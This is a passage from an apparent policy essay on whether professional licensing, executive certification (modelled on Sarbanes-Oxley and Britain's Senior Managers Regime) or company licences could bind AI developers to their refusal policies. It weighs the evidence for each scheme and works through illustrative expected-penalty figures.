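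Substitutes can also become easier to find with time. The anaesthesiologists withdrew so late that California could not replace them, but a customer with months to prepare can recruit more widely or redesign the task. In 2009 Ohio became the first state to replace the three-drug method with a single anaesthetic. Because the new method uses no paralysing drug, it does not need an expert to confirm that the prisoner stays unconscious. Tennessee now also uses a single drug, but its team still has to find a vein, and the attempt to execute Carruthers failed at that step.

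## Whether individual licensing could bind AI developers

AI engineers don't need a professional licence, so an engineer who helps a developer break its refusal policy has no licence to lose. Some lawyers, scientists and investors want to make a licence mandatory. The table uses four questions to compare a licence like a doctor's with the devices companies use to bind themselves.

| Device | Does it bind the policy? | Who can change it? | Who can enforce it? | What does a breach cost? |
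|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit charter | No, directors balance three interests | The board and a majority of the voting stock | Stockholders with a large enough holding | Probably a court order |
| Anthropic's trust | No, it chooses directors | Unclear, since the trust agreement is unpublished | The trustees, by replacing directors | Directors or managers may lose their posts |
| OpenAI's agreements | Only on safety and security | OpenAI, with the attorneys general's consent | Two attorneys general | Probably a court order |
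| Pledge or safety framework | Yes | The company alone | Mostly attorneys general | Up to $1 million per violation in California |
| Contract | Yes, if it names the use | The parties together | The parties, and outsiders given that right | Damages or a court order |
| Reputation | Only what outsiders notice | Nobody formally | Customers, staff and investors | Lost business and staff |
| Professional licence | Yes, if the profession has a rule | The licensing board, the legislature or a court | The licensing board | A person's career |

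Most of the devices AI companies use to bind themselves penalize the company, and a manager who profits from dropping a policy can leave before the penalty takes effect. Tsetis (2026), in *Giorgos Tsetis*, a commentary for Fortune, describes corporate fines as "just another line item" and wants executives to face personal legal consequences when they knowingly release dangerous systems. Tsetis co-founded a hair supplement company and now invests in Anthropic and xAI, so he is hardly hostile to the industry, though as an investor he wouldn't bear the liability himself.

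A doctor can't rewrite the rules of medicine before breaking them. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training by publishing a new document, and Google deleted its pledge on weapons in the same way. Licensed engineers at either company would have stayed bound until someone outside it changed the rule. Governments have changed such rules for purposes they cared about, as with the laws that protect doctors who help at executions, but a company would need a government's help to do so.

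An engineer's licensing duty would follow them to their next job, and it would also bind engineers at rival companies in the same country. In the earlier game between a developer and its rival, each gains 1 point by racing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). A guaranteed penalty of more than 1 point for racing would therefore make restraint the better choice for both, and neither would have to trust the other's promise. If one professional rule had covered the staff of both Anthropic and OpenAI, OpenAI would have found it much harder to accept the Pentagon's terms after Anthropic refused them.

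### What makes AI different from medicine

A doctor's refusal can stop an execution because the prison needs somebody with medical skills in the room. A released model can answer millions of requests without an engineer present, and the people who trained it will never see most of them. An engineer's refusal therefore matters only at a few points, such as when a company wants to train a version that refuses less or approve its release.

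A company can make some exceptions to its refusal policy without involving an engineer. Anthropic could have waived its two limits for the Pentagon just by signing an amended contract, which would have put no engineer's licence at risk. To cover such decisions, licensing would have to apply to executives.

Many people also share responsibility for a model. Some gather the data, some train or test the model, and some negotiate what customers may do with it. Each can reasonably say that somebody else made the important decision.

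AI engineers have no settled code of practice either. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), computer scientists and software engineers lack a concrete ethical framework for making decisions. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma, who has made the fullest proposal for licensing AI engineers, concedes that existing standards are "threadbare" beside medicine's. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she contrasts them with psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which took thousands of experts six years. Another law professor, Bryan Choi, doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because their field is new and they disagree about good practice. Sharma replies that these are reasons to create a profession, which would force the field to mature.

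Her reply is more convincing for technical standards than for refusals. Engineers could probably agree on how to test a model for errors, but many think building weapons for their own country is honourable. A profession that voted on military work might well adopt a weaker rule than Anthropic's.

Work can also move abroad. In an interview in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* (Gosier, 2026), Sharma pointed out that comparably powerful models already come from China. A country could require a licensed engineer's approval for every model sold within its borders, wherever it was built. That would protect local customers from a careless foreign developer, but it wouldn't stop a foreign government from using a foreign model on its own citizens.

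### Why the model can't hold the licence

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has drafted a state law that would let AI diagnose patients and prescribe drugs without a human supervising each case. This comes close to licensing the model itself, which might seem natural because the model is present at every request. But the bill gives the licence to the company that supplies the service, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains. If the state took more than 90 days to decide, the company would automatically get a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Legislators introduced earlier versions of the bill in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed.

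Licensing a model amounts to licensing the company that owns it. The threat of losing a licence deters a doctor from misconduct because she would lose her income and career, but a model has no income or career to lose. If a board suspended a model, the owner would lose the revenue, and could release a slightly different model under a new name. Unlike a hospital with its doctors, the owner could also use training to change any aversion to suspension the model might have.

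### Engineers who approve a release

Sharma would require a federal licence for anyone who builds commercial AI products, but not for academic researchers or open-source contributors. A licensing body with expert and lay members would decide which tasks count as AI engineering. It isn't obvious, for example, whether someone who only compiles training data should need a licence.

Sharma deals with shared responsibility by borrowing a rule applied after the Hyatt Regency collapse. The engineers' professional society held that the engineer who approved the final design with a seal was responsible for all of it, including parts that others had handled. Under the same rule, an AI engineer who approved a release would be responsible for everything from the choice of data to the final safety tests.

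That engineer could refuse an order by citing the profession's rules. In Sharma's example, if the profession prohibited openly releasing highly capable models, Meta could not require its engineers to do so. She told Gosier that a licence would let engineers dissent without resigning. Their employer might still dismiss them, but they could take the licence to a competitor or start their own company.

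AI engineers' pay may make the threat of losing a licence weaker than it is for doctors. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer will receive $2 million in stock if she stays another year, and loses it if she refuses to approve a release. Losing her licence would cost her $700,000 a year for ten years, or $7 million. On money alone, she refuses only if the chance of losing the licence is more than

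$2 million ÷ $7 million ≈ 29 per cent.

The doctor in the earlier example stood to lose $150,000 by refusing and $3 million by losing her licence, so a chance above 5 per cent of losing it was enough to make refusing the better financial choice. Few boards are likely to bring that chance to 29 per cent. Sharma says state medical boards lack the staff and money to enforce their standards properly, and she wants Congress to fund a federal board generously.

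The company could also look for somebody else to sign. If ten engineers are qualified and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is only

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent.

A clear rule would raise that figure, because it would give all ten the same reason to refuse. Software may eventually replace some of the people whose refusal matters, leaving a company with fewer engineers to persuade. Bellack (2026), in *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification*, argues for licensing software engineers and also expects AI coding to eliminate the traditional junior engineer's job.

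Sharma also wants people harmed by AI to be able to sue engineers for malpractice. Courts would judge an engineer by the profession's customary practice. She presents this as protection against unreasonable lawsuits, but it would also protect engineers who follow a bad custom. If every developer has agreed to allow all lawful uses, an engineer who does the same is following customary practice.

The idea of licensing programmers is decades old, as Schneier on Security's *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) notes, and little has come of it. The surgeon Dana Suskind called for the lesser step of an oath in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (2025). An oath might strengthen some engineers' resolve, but without a board to enforce it, they lose nothing by breaking it. Sharma expects professionalisation to take years, and told Gosier that it was "not a quick fix".

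### Executives who certify

Executives could be easier to cover than engineers, because there are few of them and they approve the contracts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify its financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison.

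*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) argues that AI developers resemble companies before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, because they report on their own safety tests without independent verification or personal liability for misrepresentation. A similar law for refusal policies might require the chief executive to certify every quarter that the published list of prohibitions is accurate and that a regulator has seen every exception. The regulator would need staff with security clearances to check classified contracts.

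Requiring executives to certify compliance personally would directly address secret exceptions, which most of the companies' own methods of binding themselves handle badly. It would not keep a prohibition in force, because an executive could truthfully certify that the company had dropped it. Prosecutors would also have to prove what the executive knew. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the Sarbanes-Oxley certification rule, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

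Some legislators would go beyond certification. In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had a bill before Congress that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill might cover another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not a lawful surveillance contract.

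### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain has tried a broader kind of personal accountability in banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Since March 2016, each bank's most senior managers have needed regulators' approval, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. The bank itself must certify the next tier of risk-taking staff as fit for their jobs.

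Senior managers must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their areas. The law firm Kingsley Napley notes that this is milder than the original plan, which would have presumed them responsible. A manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years. Banks must also obtain references from previous employers when they appoint senior staff, so that they learn of past misconduct.

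An AI developer under such a regime might have one manager responsible for exceptions to its usage policy and another for testing unreleased models. At OpenAI, a named manager would have had to show that it was reasonable to resume the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

People in finance generally report that the regime changed behaviour. In 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, surveyed 140 firms, and about 95 per cent said the regime had a positive effect on individuals (*Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, 2020). An earlier trade association survey of 60 senior managers at 25 banks found more caution about risk at the top but less evidence of change further down (Mondaq, *Banks are now less likely to take risks*).

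This evidence is weak. Managers have a reason to tell their regulator they behave better now, and neither survey compared them with similar managers outside the regime. Banks also faced stricter capital rules after the crisis, which could have made them more cautious anyway. The regulator couldn't tell whether the regime had led banks to cut managers' pay more often or by larger amounts after something went wrong.

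*Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024), based on interviews with senior insiders, gives a more mixed account. Interviewees said that managers made decisions more conscientiously and documented them better, but that some avoided risk or called in lawyers to protect themselves. Some firms wrote vague references because they worried that former employees would sue over bad ones. The regime had little effect on recruitment, which is some evidence against the fear that personal liability would drive executives out of AI.

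Penalties for managers have been rare. Oxford Law Blogs (2023) counted only one by January 2023, for a fraction of the manager's annual pay, and observed that companies are easier targets than individuals because they have more money and a penalty is less personal for them. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration. Hickman and Brener's interviewees disagreed about whether the lack of enforcement meant that the regime had failed or had prevented misconduct.

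Defensive managers might be useful at an AI developer if they turned down risky contracts. But they might instead just ask a lawyer for a letter confirming that a contract was legal. Such a letter would be easy to get when the customer demands all lawful uses, and it would help them show that they had taken reasonable steps.

The British government is now loosening the regime. HM Treasury wants to halve the regime's regulatory burden, and plans to remove the certification of less senior staff, and the requirement to repeat it every year, from primary legislation (Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6*). Banks couldn't rewrite the rules themselves, but after ten years of complaints about paperwork, the government is making some of the changes they wanted.

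Regulators have also considered whether each financial firm should have a senior manager responsible for AI, but most responses opposed the idea, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI governance is becoming named accountability*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that a parliamentary committee has asked for guidance by the end of 2026 on what senior managers must do to prevent harm from AI. Both proposals concern financial firms that use AI, not the companies that develop it.

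### A licence for the company

Most proposals that reached Congress in 2025 and 2026 would regulate companies or their models rather than license individuals. Prominent scientists have asked for the same.

| Proposal | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Government testing before release, with daily fines for violations |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Registration and yearly audits for large developers, plus emergency powers |
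| Senate draft, September 2026 | A duty of care, and power to block unsafe models |
| Yoshua Bengio, September 2026 | Licences for frontier AI, as for nuclear power |
| Geoffrey Hinton, October 2026 | Approval of AI systems, as for new drugs |

(The table draws on Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, *Congress moves at tech pace*, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stanciuc (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*, and Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*.)

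A company licensing requirement would apply to all domestic rivals, and a developer that lost its licence could lose its whole business. In the inequality between pressures and devices, the loss L would therefore be very large. But p, the probability that the penalty is imposed, might be tiny, because a regulator would hesitate to shut down a company whose models hospitals, banks and the army use every day. Barring one executive is a much more believable threat, since the company can carry on without that person.

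These proposals also focus mainly on whether a model is dangerous. A regulator could require models to refuse to help with biological weapons without taking a position on whether a developer should sell to a police force that tracks demonstrators. To protect a developer's refusal to make such a sale, legislators would have to write the prohibited use into the licence conditions.

### Entry barriers, scapegoats and state control

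Economists have long complained that licensing protects people who already have licences. Sharma accepts part of this criticism. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She would give the board equal numbers of outsiders and practising engineers, and let the Federal Trade Commission challenge anticompetitive rules. Licensing companies raises a similar problem, because a large developer can afford audits that might ruin a small one. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by requiring audits only of developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

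Personal liability can also fall on the wrong person. Mark Taylor, a former head of financial crime compliance for Goldman Sachs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, wants Britain to hold chief executives and business leaders personally liable instead of compliance chiefs (Comsure's *End Personal Liability for Compliance Chiefs and MLROs*). As a former compliance chief, Taylor has an interest in this change, but he has a point. An AI developer could give a junior safety manager the duty to approve releases, ignore that person's warnings, and let them take the blame. The duty should therefore fall on whoever has the power to refuse the contract.

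State control is a more serious objection for refusal policies, because the government that grants a licence may also be the customer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer makes $20 billion a year in profit from models it can sell only under a federal licence. If it sees a 5 per cent chance that refusing a military contract will cost it the licence for a year, the expected penalty is

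0.05 × $20 billion = $1 billion.

In the first example, a threat worth $600 million was already enough to make the developer give in. There are some signs of this danger with licensing too. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's unpublished August 2026 framework for the most advanced models is voluntary in name only. The same administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk five months earlier.

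One way to reduce this danger is to keep the licence out of the government's direct control. Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, which the government would authorise and oversee, certify developers who choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. A president would then have to pressure a certifier rather than suspend a licence directly, though the government could still withdraw the certifier's authority. The protection from lawsuits would also remove one reason for developers to prevent misuse, unless certification required them to keep their prohibitions.

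Legislators could also forbid a licensing authority from punishing a developer for declining to sell. Such a clause would be worth having, but how well it protected developers would depend on the courts, and two courts have already disagreed about whether procurement law allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic.
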